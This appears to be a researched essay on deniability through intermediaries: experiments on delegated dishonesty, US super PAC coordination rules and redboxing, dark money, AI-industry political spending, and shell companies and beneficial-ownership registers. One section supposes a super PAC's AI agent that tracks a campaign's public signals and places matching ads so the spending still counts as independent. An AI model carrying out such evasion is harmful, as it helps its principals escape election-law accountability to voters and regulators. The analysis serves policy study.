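People do exploit what others cannot see. In another experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang kept the other player from knowing whether the dictator or something else had made the choice, and dictators again became less generous. This design broke the links of identity and control, whereas the unclicked button affected only fault.

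In another version, several dictators decided together. The fair outcome went ahead if even one of them chose it, so a selfish outcome meant that every one of them had been selfish. Deniability can't explain why selfishness still rose. A better explanation is that each dictator felt less responsible as one of a group, which is the problem of many hands on a small scale.

Spiekermann describes an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner that tested appearances more directly. Through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*, 701 members of the public decided how they would share either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger, who would only sometimes learn the total. A gift of €500 looks like a fair half if the stranger thinks there was only €1,000. Among people with €3,000, the share who gave exactly €500 was 2.6% when the stranger would learn the total and 7.6% when the stranger wouldn't. So some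 people will give just enough to look fair, but they were a small minority in this experiment.

Handing a decision to an impersonal process may win less forgiveness than people expect. Spiekermann also reports a game by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player proposed how to split $10 and the other could accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer an even split, offer $8 for themselves and $2 for the other, or let a coin toss decide between the two. Among proposers, 81% called the coin toss fair, and on average they guessed that 76% of receivers would agree, but only 51% did. The proposers profited from the coin on average and seem to have persuaded themselves that others would accept it as neutral.

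A principal who gives an AI agent a goal has far more influence over the result than one who flips a coin. But the gap between the two groups suggests that the people who lost out may not accept "the system decided" as an excuse.

In the die-roll project, Köbis and colleagues asked 98 people to read the principals' written instructions and judge how honest they were. The raters didn't know whether a principal had written to a person or a machine, and they saw no consistent difference between the two. They classed 40% of the instructions as requests to cheat, while the principals themselves classed 25% that way. The raters took most of the extra cases as requests for partial cheating.

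Some raters may have misread innocent instructions. GPT-4 classified 26% of the same texts as dishonest, close to the principals' own figure. Some principals may also have hinted at cheating and later understated what they meant. In either case, a vague written instruction protects a principal less than it may seem to, because a stranger who reads it may infer dishonest intent. A dial setting gives the stranger much less evidence of that intent.

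Raters in the die-roll project could spot dishonest instructions, but nobody could fine or penalise the principals who gave them. The project therefore doesn't show whether people are more lenient towards someone who cheated through a machine than towards someone who cheated through a person. The researchers also asked principals how guilty and how responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

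### From die rolls to firms, campaigns and states

Participants in the first two studies could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Larger sums would tempt people more, but they would also make a lie feel more serious and attract more scrutiny, and the data don't show which effect would be stronger. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which behaviour in the die-roll task predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, but these are all petty forms of dishonesty by individuals. Most participants in the project were American volunteers recruited online, who had no reason to fear being caught.

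The results probably apply best to someone like a sales manager who gives an AI agent a revenue target but would be embarrassed to type "lie to the customers". That manager faces roughly the same choice as a participant with the dial. Köbis and colleagues mention RealPage's rental-pricing program, which was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", a goal with no explicit reference to price-fixing. The US Justice Department sued RealPage over the program in 2024.

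Firms also have features that the experiments left out. Their lawyers may forbid an instruction or advise people not to write it down. Several managers may each approve part of a plan, as with the group of dictators. A firm also deals with the same contractors for years and can learn which ones get results without asking how they do it, so the hiring experiments are a better guide than a single set of die rolls. None of the experiments tested colluding teams of people and machines.

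A political campaign has even more reason to care about appearances, because voters can punish it on suspicion alone. The laboratory games mostly measure a private discomfort that people feel even when nobody is watching. A campaign manager may feel no such discomfort and still want an intermediary to keep the candidate's name out of the newspapers.

This applies most strongly to states. An intelligence service that hires criminals to break into a rival's computers has usually decided explicitly what it wants, and its officers may regard the work as a duty, so a vague instruction would do little to ease their consciences. They need an intermediary so that the victim cannot prove who gave the order, or cannot do much about it, which was not a concern for participants in die-roll studies.

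## Outside spending in elections: legal independence and undisclosed donors

When a candidate in the United States wants an opponent attacked on television, an outside group can buy the advertisement and spend as much as it likes, as long as it acts independently of the campaign. The candidate doesn't have to pay for the advertisement or appear in it, and can deny having any control over it. The group's donors may also be hard to trace, because only the group's name appears on the advertisement.

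### Why independent spending has no limit

US election law distinguishes contributions from independent expenditures. A contribution is money or anything else of value given to a candidate or party, and Congress has limited how much each donor may give. An independent expenditure pays for the spender's own message about a candidate, without coordination with that candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government limit contributions but not independent expenditures.

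Sharma explains in *Voters Need to Know* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2021) that the Court was worried mainly about a quid pro quo, in which an official trades a favour for money. A contribution can be the money in such a trade, but the Court thought the "absence of prearrangement and coordination" made a trade less likely when the spender acted alone.

Two rulings in 2010 built on this reasoning. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court extended it to corporations, concluding that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then struck down limits on what individuals could give to groups that only spend independently, reasoning that contributions to fund such spending can't corrupt anyone if the spending itself can't. These groups became known as super PACs (political action committees). They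 can take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but they cannot give any of it to a candidate.

Super PACs spent about $62 million on federal elections in 2010 and more than $2 billion in 2020. The rulings probably caused a good part of this growth. Spencer and Wood, whose work Sharma cites, used the states as a natural experiment, because only some had banned corporate or union political spending before *Citizens United*. In the states whose bans the ruling overrode, spending by outside groups nearly doubled.

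### Does independence prevent corruption?

Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the civil regulator of campaign money, defends the Court's premise. He argues that a corrupt bargain needs direct contact, so the law should forbid only contact that gives a spender and a candidate a chance to make one. His argument works well for a stranger who buys an advertisement unasked. The stranger may get the message wrong and hurt the candidate, which is one reason candidates prefer to control their own advertising.

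The argument is weaker for groups that are independent of the candidate in name only. Candidates have set up super PACs run by friends, relatives and former staff. The super PAC of Jon Huntsman, a former governor of Utah, got most of its money from his father. People this close to a candidate hardly need to discuss an advertisement to know what the candidate would like.

If the coordination rules are meant to prevent bargains, they also restrict the wrong conversations. They limit what a campaign and a spender may say to each other about advertising. But the main rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, expressly protects a candidate's answer to a question about their position on legislation, which is what someone hoping to buy a vote would want to discuss. An explicit trade of a vote for advertising would still be bribery. But a donor can ask where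 a candidate stands on a bill, hear a welcome answer, and spend a million dollars on the candidate's behalf without breaking the coordination rule.

Michael Gilbert and Brian Barnes, two legal scholars whom Sharma discusses, dispute the idea that keeping outside spenders and campaigns apart limits how much the spenders can help a candidate. They argue that a spender who gets the message slightly wrong can make up for it by spending more. If an independent advertisement is half as useful as one the campaign designed, then $2 million of independent advertising is worth as much to the candidate as $1 million of the campaign's own, and the spender faces no spending limit.

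Outside money can also influence politicians without any bargain, and the Court doesn't count this kind of influence as corruption. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. It aimed to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and reward allies in both parties. Other legislators could see the consequences of opposing or supporting the industry without ever meeting a donor.

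How often outside spending buys an official favour is hard to measure, because both sides of a bribe have reason to hide it. There is much better evidence on whether the spending is independent. *The Illusion of Independence* (2023), a report by the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, concluded that outside groups had routinely coordinated with campaigns since 2010. That conclusion depends partly on how coordination is defined.

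### The federal coordination test

By statute, spending counts as a contribution if the spender cooperates or consults with a candidate or party, or acts at their "request or suggestion". The FEC turned this rule into a three-part test (payment, content and conduct), and an advertisement is coordinated only if it meets all three parts. Suppose a group spends $500,000 on a television advertisement that tells voters to reject a senator, two weeks before the election.

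The payment requirement is easily met. Someone other than the candidate or party must have paid for at least some of the advertisement, and the group did.

The content part covers advertisements that expressly tell people to vote for or against a candidate, and those that no reasonable person could read any other way. It also covers any advertisement that refers to a House or Senate candidate and runs in their state or district in the 90 days before their election. For presidential candidates, the period runs from 120 days before the state's primary until the general election. Broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election also qualify, as does anything that republishes the campaign's material. The group's advertisement easily meets this part. A vaguer advertisement that ran a year earlier might not, no matter how much the campaign had helped write it.

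Most disputes are about conduct. Any one of five kinds is enough.

| Conduct | What counts | Does it still count if the key information was public? |
|---|---|---|
| Request or suggestion | The candidate or party asks for the advertisement, or agrees when the spender proposes it | Yes |
| Material involvement | The candidate or party takes part in decisions about content, audience, medium, outlet, timing or size | No |
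| Substantial discussion | The two sides discuss the advertisement, and the spender learns campaign plans or needs that matter to it | No |
| Common vendor | A firm that served the campaign in the previous 120 days helps make the advertisement and uses or passes on what it learned | No |
| Former staff | Someone who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days uses or passes on what they learned | No |

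The campaign and the spender need not have agreed on anything. A vendor or group can protect itself with a "firewall", a written policy that separates the people who work for the campaign from those who work for the spender. The protection lapses if specific information shows that the campaign's plans reached the spender anyway.

Super PACs may not contribute to candidates, so a coordinated advertisement by a super PAC is illegal whatever it costs. If an individual pays for the advertisement, the cost counts towards the contribution limit, which is lower than the price of most worthwhile advertising. If the coordination happened only through a shared vendor or a former employee, the spender has made a contribution but the candidate has not accepted one, so the candidate can benefit from an illegal contribution without breaking the rule.

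All of this is hard to prove. The FEC investigates only after voting that there is "reason to believe" someone broke the law, so the person complaining needs evidence at the start. But the best evidence is usually a private conversation that only an investigation would uncover.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the test for coordination should depend on contact. Richard Briffault suggests that a close relationship and a common purpose should be enough. Richard Hasen replies that the law requires explicit interaction, though he would treat a candidate's help with a super PAC's fundraising as coordination. Brent Ferguson proposes a middle course, in which spending would be coordinated once a candidate has done something to show how much they would value it, as campaigns now routinely do on their own websites.

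### Redboxing: instructions in plain sight

In redboxing, a campaign posts a public message telling friendly super PACs what advertising it would like. The name comes from the red border that campaigns often put around the message.

On 11 October 2018 the campaign of Jon Tester, a Democratic senator from Montana, changed 56 words on its website. The new text, behind a red box about what Montanans "need to know", called his opponent Matt Rosendale "no friend of veterans", listed four of Rosendale's votes and linked to seven pages of supporting documents. Five days later two super PACs, VoteVets and Majority Forward, bought $850,000 of airtime. Their advertisement showed a Vietnam veteran criticising Rosendale for each of those votes.

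Rosendale's campaign did the same thing. On 17 October it added two points about Tester's record on guns to its own redbox. The same day, the National Rifle Association ordered about $93,000 of radio advertisements against Tester.

Sharma traces the practice to party staff looking for ways to guide super PACs after *Citizens United*. They first advised candidates simply to post their best attacks, but super PACs couldn't tell which messages were meant for them. After the election, staff from campaigns, parties and super PACs met to compare notes and settled on the red box. When super PACs complained that checking so many websites every day took too long, campaigns added the date and time of each update, and the parties built sites that collected the messages in one place.

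Campaigns also developed a code in these messages for the kind of advertising they want. Writing that voters need to "see" something is a request for television, "read" is a request for direct mail, and see "on the go" is a request for digital advertising. Some pages also supply video footage. In September 2020 the House Republicans' campaign committee posted an attack on a Florida congresswoman with a folder of clips, and within days a super PAC was running an advertisement that used them.

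The practice was still common in 2026. NOTUS's *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races* found more than a dozen Democratic candidates using it in the closest contests. James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas who often criticised "billionaire mega-donors", asked for messages about insulin costs, Canadian prescription drugs and "puppet politicians". A super PAC funded mainly by the billionaire Reid Hoffman ran an advertisement that used all three. In New Hampshire, Maura Sullivan's page said that her "name should come up within the first five seconds of any ad". VoteVets ran an ad that named her after 11 seconds. Fewer Republican candidates used redboxes. Scott Singer, a Republican in Florida, hid the link to his in a thin line at the bottom of his website. Five Democrats took their pages down after NOTUS asked about them.

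An *Election Law Journal* study of the 2022 midterms found 429 redboxes from 240 candidates in 130 races, according to the blog post *Check the (Red) Box*. Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know that "Redboxing" Remains a Widespread Problem* quotes the study's main finding, that these candidates often benefited from super PAC spending "hundreds of times greater" than that for candidates who did not redbox. That difference doesn't measure the effect of redboxes, because close races attract super PACs whatever is on a candidate's website and also give candidates the most reason to post a redbox. One of the study's two authors also leads Campaign Legal Center's work on campaign finance. The individual cases are better evidence, because the advertisements repeat particular votes, phrases and footage from the redboxes within days.

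Sharma argues that a redbox is a "request or suggestion", the one kind of conduct for which the coordination rule has no exception for public information. The FEC, however, has decided that a request on a public website for a general audience doesn't count. This is sensible in one respect, because otherwise a candidate who told a rally that voters ought to hear about an opponent's record could turn every supporter's advertisement into an illegal contribution. But a redbox may list ZIP codes to target, which is of no use to a voter. Sharma has the better reading of the text, but for now campaigns can rely on the FEC's. Sean Cooksey, a former Republican commissioner, told NOTUS that critics of redboxing were "pearl-clutching".

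Redboxing is unusual among ways of avoiding accountability because almost nothing about it is secret. Anyone can read the campaign's request and watch the advertisement that follows, but the campaign can still deny control because the regulator doesn't treat the message as a request. Sharma argues that redboxing also lets candidates avoid the cost of negative advertising and the damage it would do to their own reputations.

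### What NRSC v. FEC changed

On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the separate limits on how much political parties could spend in coordination with their candidates.

The limits had survived a challenge in 2001, when the Court accepted that a donor might get around the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving a much larger sum to a party, which could then spend it however the candidate wanted. FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains why the Court changed its mind. It now accepts only one reason for restricting campaign money, preventing quid pro quo corruption or its appearance, and it thinks other rules already stop donors from using parties this way. Money that a donor gives to a party and directs to a particular candidate counts towards the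 donor's limit for that candidate. Candidates and parties must also publish what they receive and spend.

Most of the coordination rules remain. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the ruling does not change how much individuals and PACs may give to a party or the restrictions on coordinated spending by individuals, PACs and super PACs. A party can now plan an advertisement with its candidate and pay the whole bill, but a super PAC still cannot. Later that summer, both parties' House campaign committees still had redboxing pages for outside groups.

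The ruling may slightly improve accountability if it moves money from super PACs to parties. When a party and its candidate openly produce an advertisement together, voters know whom to blame, and the party's donors are on record. But the Court's confidence in disclosure is less convincing when the money comes through a group that doesn't have to name its donors.

### Where the trail stops

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a "social welfare" organisation, a type of non-profit called a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code. The organisation gives the money to a super PAC, which passes it to a second super PAC with a friendlier name, and the second one buys an advertisement.

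A viewer sees only the name of the second super PAC. Its FEC filings list the first super PAC as the source of the money, and the first super PAC's filings list the non-profit. The public record ends there because a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose its donors. The donor can therefore stay anonymous even when everyone in the chain obeys the disclosure rules. Election spending by groups that don't disclose their funding sources is called "dark money". Congress could require more disclosure, but the Constitution gives anonymous donors some protection.

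Federal law does forbid people from contributing in another person's name or knowingly letting someone else use theirs. The person who lends the name is called a straw donor. If the donor had given the $1 million to a friend and told her to pass it to a super PAC as her own gift, both would have broken the law.

The friend and the non-profit differ mainly in what the donor asked them to do. A non-profit that receives money for its general work, and then decides for itself to support a super PAC, is the true source of that contribution. If the donor had told it where to send the money, it would look much more like a straw donor. An experienced donor doesn't need to give that instruction, because they can choose a non-profit that already supports the super PACs they favor. Like the developer who told a consultant to "solve the problem", the donor can predict the outcome without leaving a specific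 instruction for anyone to find.

This makes the total hard to estimate. Researchers can add up what super PACs report receiving from non-profits, but the sums don't show who gave the non-profits the money. Researchers who start from the donors can count only publicly known gifts to non-profits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which uses this second approach, estimates that AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The figure is best treated as a minimum.

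### The AI industry's money in 2026

The two networks that spent the most on AI policy in those elections were on opposite sides. Leading the Future opposes regulations that it says would hold back innovation, while Public First Action wants safety rules for AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and traced the funding behind both networks.

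| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) non-profit |
| Must name its donors | Yes | No |
| Main known funders | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($125 million in all) | The AI company Anthropic ($40 million) |
| Group aimed at Democrats | Think Big ($20 million) | Jobs and Democracy PAC ($15.4 million) |
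| Group aimed at Republicans | American Mission ($20 million) | Defending Our Values PAC ($7.9 million) |

Leading the Future funded both Think Big, whose ad in Utah praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, whose ad in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's groups also supported candidates from both parties, with Defending Our Values backing a Texas Republican and Jobs and Democracy backing a Texas Democrat. None of the four ads mentioned AI, and the groups' names gave no sign that AI companies or investors had paid for the ads.

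The two networks used the same kind of branding, but Leading the Future's funding is easier to trace. It is itself a super PAC, so a voter in Utah could follow the filings from Think Big back to the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. Few voters will do this, but journalists did. In the other network, filings trace the money only as far as Public First Action, a non-profit. The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million largely because Anthropic announced it.

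Anthropic also stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, according to Sledge. Yet Public First Action passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. Other donors may have supplied all of that, but a restricted gift that pays for a group's offices and lobbying still frees its other funds for advertising. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered, because the non-profit doesn't have to publicly disclose who its donors are or what each gift paid for.

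The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for the Democratic nomination in a New York City district. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, which the observers he interviewed attributed to the public's growing dislike of AI. If the observers are right, the funders feared a backlash despite the groups' neutral names, so disclosure may have had some effect, at least where reporters had filings to read.

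### A regulator without a quorum

Throughout this period, the FEC, the agency responsible for enforcing these rules, had too few members to do so. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most important decisions need four votes. *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025), a report for Congress, describes the departures. Cooksey resigned in January 2025. President Trump then dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, though she and some members of Congress dispute that he had the power to. Allen Dickerson left at the end of April, and from 1 May the commission had only three members. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, left that October, leaving two Democrats.

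The commission had lost its quorum three times before, but never for longer than about nine months. Without a quorum, it cannot open investigations, impose penalties, make rules or issue advisory opinions. Its staff still publish campaign finance reports, and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes.

There were 190 unresolved cases in December 2025, according to NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing*. A year later there were more than 300, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. Once a case passes that limit, the commission can no longer seek a penalty, even if the spender is known and the coordination is provable.

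By early December 2026, a remedy was close. Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February, and a Senate committee approved them on 1 December. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December. Before the vote, the reform group Issue One released a statement welcoming their confirmation, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

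Confirmation would give the commission four members, two from each party. Any enforcement action needs four votes, so each commissioner could block it. Even at full strength the commission has often deadlocked along party lines, so a restored quorum would not guarantee that it clears the backlog.

### An AI agent that follows public signals

The coordination rule doesn't mention software. Suppose a super PAC gives an AI agent an advertising budget and tells it to help a candidate win. The agent has no contact with the campaign. It checks the candidate's website every few minutes, processes each speech and post, tracks where the campaign is buying airtime, and writes and places advertisements to match.

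The agent's work meets the payment part of the test because the super PAC is paying for it. Advertisements that name the candidate in the last weeks of the race meet the content part. Free posts from social media accounts probably don't, because most of the content part applies only to "public communications", and the FEC's definition of that term excludes online material that nobody has paid to place.

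But the agent's work would probably not meet the conduct part. Everything the agent used was public, which rules out four of the five kinds of conduct. The fifth is a request or suggestion. If the campaign has posted a redbox, the FEC treats it as a message to the general public. If it hasn't, there may be no request, because the agent worked out the campaign's needs from its ordinary behaviour. The spending would then count as independent, even if the advertisements were almost identical to the ones the campaign would have made itself.

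This would weaken the Court's premise further. Independent spending is supposed to be a poor substitute for the campaign's own, partly because outsiders are slow to notice what a candidate needs. Super PAC staff used to complain about having to check websites once a day. Software can check them constantly, so the candidate loses less by not controlling the spending.

Campaigns could also publish files that only software would look for, whereas Singer's nearly invisible link was still meant for human readers. Such a file would be open to everyone, but no voter would read it. To stop this, the FEC would have to consider whom a message was meant for as well as who could have found it.

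The result changes if the agent receives anything private. A consulting firm might plan the campaign's advertising and, within 120 days, also run the super PAC's agent. If the agent can draw on the firm's work for the campaign, the campaign's plans may shape the super PAC's advertisements, which the common-vendor standard forbids. A firewall would then have to separate the stored data as well as the staff. It is less clear whether a company that merely hosts the AI model for both sides would count as a common vendor. The rule covers firms hired to create, produce or distribute the advertisement, and a model provider could argue that it only sells access to a general tool.

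An AI agent might leave better evidence than a human strategist. A super PAC employee who looks at a redbox each morning doesn't have to write down why the group made a particular advertisement. An agent might have written instructions to watch the candidate's media page and make the advertisements requested there, and its logs could show which page it read before each purchase. That would be strong evidence that the group was acting on a request. But under the FEC's current reading of the law, the request would still be lawful, and four commissioners would have to agree to an investigation before the FEC could demand the logs.

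## Shell companies and the search for the real owner

Donors can hide behind companies as well as non-profits, and companies can hide much more than donations. A company is a legal person, so it can hold a bank account, own a house, rent a server and sue people in its own name. Those who deal with it may never learn who owns it.

A shell company has a legal identity and little else. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman) reports that people can set one up within hours or days, for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding shares in other businesses, but they also appeal to people with something to hide. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes a seller who described a company as "a person you control… yet cannot be held accountable for its actions".

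### Nominees, layers and borders

The simplest way to hide a company's owner is to use a nominee, someone who lends their name to the company and acts on another person's instructions. A nominee director signs the company's documents, and a nominee shareholder holds shares in name only for the real owner. Formation agents, the firms that set up companies for clients, often supply nominees as well.

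In December 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran, in breach of international sanctions. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane. New Zealand law required the company to name one director but not its owners, and the director it named was a nominee. Findley and colleagues wrote in their book that the people behind the shipment were still unknown and at large.

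Owners can also add layers. A second company owns the first, a third owns the second, and each may be in a different country with its own courts and secrecy rules. Police powers mostly stop at the border, so an investigator needs foreign help at each step. Even full cooperation is useless if the agent who formed the top company never asked who the client was because, as one agent told the researchers, "no information is taken, so none can be given".

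### Who counts as the real owner

The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of whose name is on the papers. Laws usually test for both ownership and control. The UK's term is "person with significant control". *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), guidance from Companies House, the UK's company registrar, explains that this can mean someone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, someone who can appoint or remove directors, or someone who influences key decisions in another way, even without formally owning anything. American law has also combined a 25% threshold with a test of "substantial control".

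Suppose the planning official from the invented case gets a court order and learns that Larch Ltd holds the AI agent's account. Mere Ltd owns 60% of Larch, Northgate Ltd owns 60% of Mere, and the property developer owns 60% of Northgate. An investor who has never heard of the official owns the other 40% of Larch.

The developer's share of Larch is the product of the stakes along the chain, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%. If Larch made £100,000 and every company passed on all its profits, the developer would receive £21,600 and the investor £40,000. A 25% threshold applied only to these shares would identify the investor but not the developer.

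A control test correctly identifies the developer as Larch's real owner. With 60% of the votes in Northgate, the developer can choose its directors. Those directors decide how Northgate votes in Mere, and so choose Mere's directors, who choose Larch's. The developer runs Larch even though it has a right to only about a fifth of the profits, and the investor can never outvote Mere.

But the developer could pay a nominee to hold the Northgate shares and vote as instructed. The developer would still meet the legal definition of a beneficial owner, but every company record would name the nominee, and the only proof of who really owns the shares might be a private agreement kept by a lawyer.

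### Posing as customers

More than 180 countries have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering. These standards require that authorities be able to find out who owns and controls a company. In practice, this usually depends on whether formation agents ask their customers for identification. Findley and colleagues tested whether agents do so by posing as customers in 2010 and 2011.

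Researchers used Google to find 3,773 firms in 182 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, and sent them 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his business confidential. Most of the emails asked what identity documents the firm would need.

The researchers varied other details at random. In the baseline email, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In a second version, he was a government procurement consultant from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In a third, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia with Muslim charities, a profile that international guidance treated as a terrorist-financing risk. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules, mentioned possible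 penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

To comply fully, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none.

The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries or 8 in developed countries to get one offer of a company without being asked for identification (the 2022 paper puts the last figure at about 10). No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Incorporation services in the United States made such offers more readily than those in any other country except Kenya, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in a separate American sample asked for certified documents. Many of the American firms were probably breaking no domestic law, since the United States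 did not license or regulate them.

Tax havens were not the worst offenders, although politicians and campaigners had long assumed they were. The most likely explanation is that the FATF and large countries, above all the United States, had pressed the havens to tighten their rules, while the large countries did less at home. The better record of poorer countries also suggests that cost was not the main obstacle.

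Obvious warning signs made little difference. Outside the American sample, the procurement consultant needed 11.3 approaches and the baseline customer 11.5, though the customer with the terrorism profile needed 18.5. Offering extra money cut the share of emails that led to a request for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%, but it did not produce more offers of fully anonymous companies, so the evidence that firms could be bribed is mixed.

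About half of the international emails and 77% of the American ones got no reply. If firms stayed silent out of suspicion, the system was working better than these figures suggest. The researchers therefore sent a harmless follow-up to firms that hadn't replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too. A bigger limitation is that the researchers never bought a company, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale.

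The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules. Findley and colleagues reported in 2022 that the share of approaches that produced an offer without identification had risen from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two pools of firms differed, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but the figures show no clear improvement.

### Three ways to keep track of owners

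Governments can require banks and formation agents to identify their customers. They can also keep a register of company owners, which either only authorities or everyone can search. Many countries combine these measures.

| | Customer checks | Private register | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the name | The customer, to a bank or formation agent | The company, to a government agency | The company, to a registrar |
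| Who can look | Authorities who know which firm to ask | Authorities, and others they approve | Anyone |
| Main strength | The firm can demand documents before it does business | Investigators have one place to search, and owners keep some privacy | Victims, journalists and rivals can search it and spot errors |
| Main weakness | The customer pays the firm that does the checking | Outsiders cannot notice a false entry | It exposes honest owners as well |

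Customer checks are called "know your customer" checks. In their original study, Findley and colleagues considered them the only realistic remedy. As far as they knew, Jersey's company register was then the only one that recorded beneficial owners. In their experiment, several countries that regulated formation agents had nearly perfect records.

The same team later approached banks, with less encouraging results. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that banks and other financial firms continued to accept customers who posed a high risk of financial crime. The FATF's president complained that most compliance staff and supervisors checked that forms were complete without looking for the real risks.

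Public registers of companies' real owners became the favoured reform of the 2010s, led by the UK and the EU, though in 2022 the EU's top court ruled against opening them to the general public. The early registers accepted what companies reported without checking it. The UK's, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX.

### The American register and its rollback

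Congress chose a private register when it passed the Corporate Transparency Act, with support from both parties, as part of a defence bill on 1 January 2021. Companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a branch of the Treasury. *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes the register as a "secure, nonpublic database".

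The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. According to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026), small businesses and others challenged the Act in court, and judges temporarily blocked it nationwide. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against Americans and then exempted every company formed in the United States. That left about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule.

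The Treasury made this permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report, and they can leave out any American owners. McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) points out that a foreign company whose owners are all American therefore doesn't have to name any of them.

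FinCEN also said it would delete the information it already held on domestic companies and US persons, identifying them by details such as a US passport or driving licence. It plans to do this only once and does not expect to delete anything filed after 10 February 2027.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The department argues that the Act calls for a "balancing test" between useful information and the burden of providing it (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, 2026). The department cited privacy, information security and public trust to justify the deletion.

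Supporters of the rollback put more weight on privacy. National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Treasury to End Dragnet Data Collection Under the Corporate Transparency Act* objects that many agencies could use the database and that it lacked the protections that apply to tax returns. It also warns that governments could use ownership records to identify donors to unpopular causes. These are serious objections to collecting data on 32 million companies, most of which had done nothing wrong.

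But the Act doesn't let the Treasury exempt companies merely because reporting is a burden. Under the test described in the Federal Register (2025), the Treasury must find that collecting information from a class of companies "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" to agencies fighting money laundering and similar crimes. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. A heavy burden may bear on the public interest, but it doesn't make the information less useful to investigators. The Treasury must therefore also rely on its other claim, that only foreign companies pose a significant risk.

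That claim is weak, because the exemption depends on where the company was formed, not who owns it. A foreign criminal can form a company in Delaware and report nothing. Findley and colleagues list cases of foreigners using American shell companies long before the Act. Teodorin Obiang, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, held a $35 million Malibu mansion through California companies, and the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout used companies in Texas, Delaware and Florida.

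Scott Greytak of Transparency International's US branch told Leddy's publication that the Treasury had effectively given drug cartels a "blueprint" for financing their operations through anonymous companies. The FACT Coalition, another campaign group, warned that the FATF might censure the United States, which it was evaluating at the time. Banks must still ask many business customers who owns them when they open an account. But FinCEN has to revise that rule too, and the rule doesn't cover companies that never open an American bank account.

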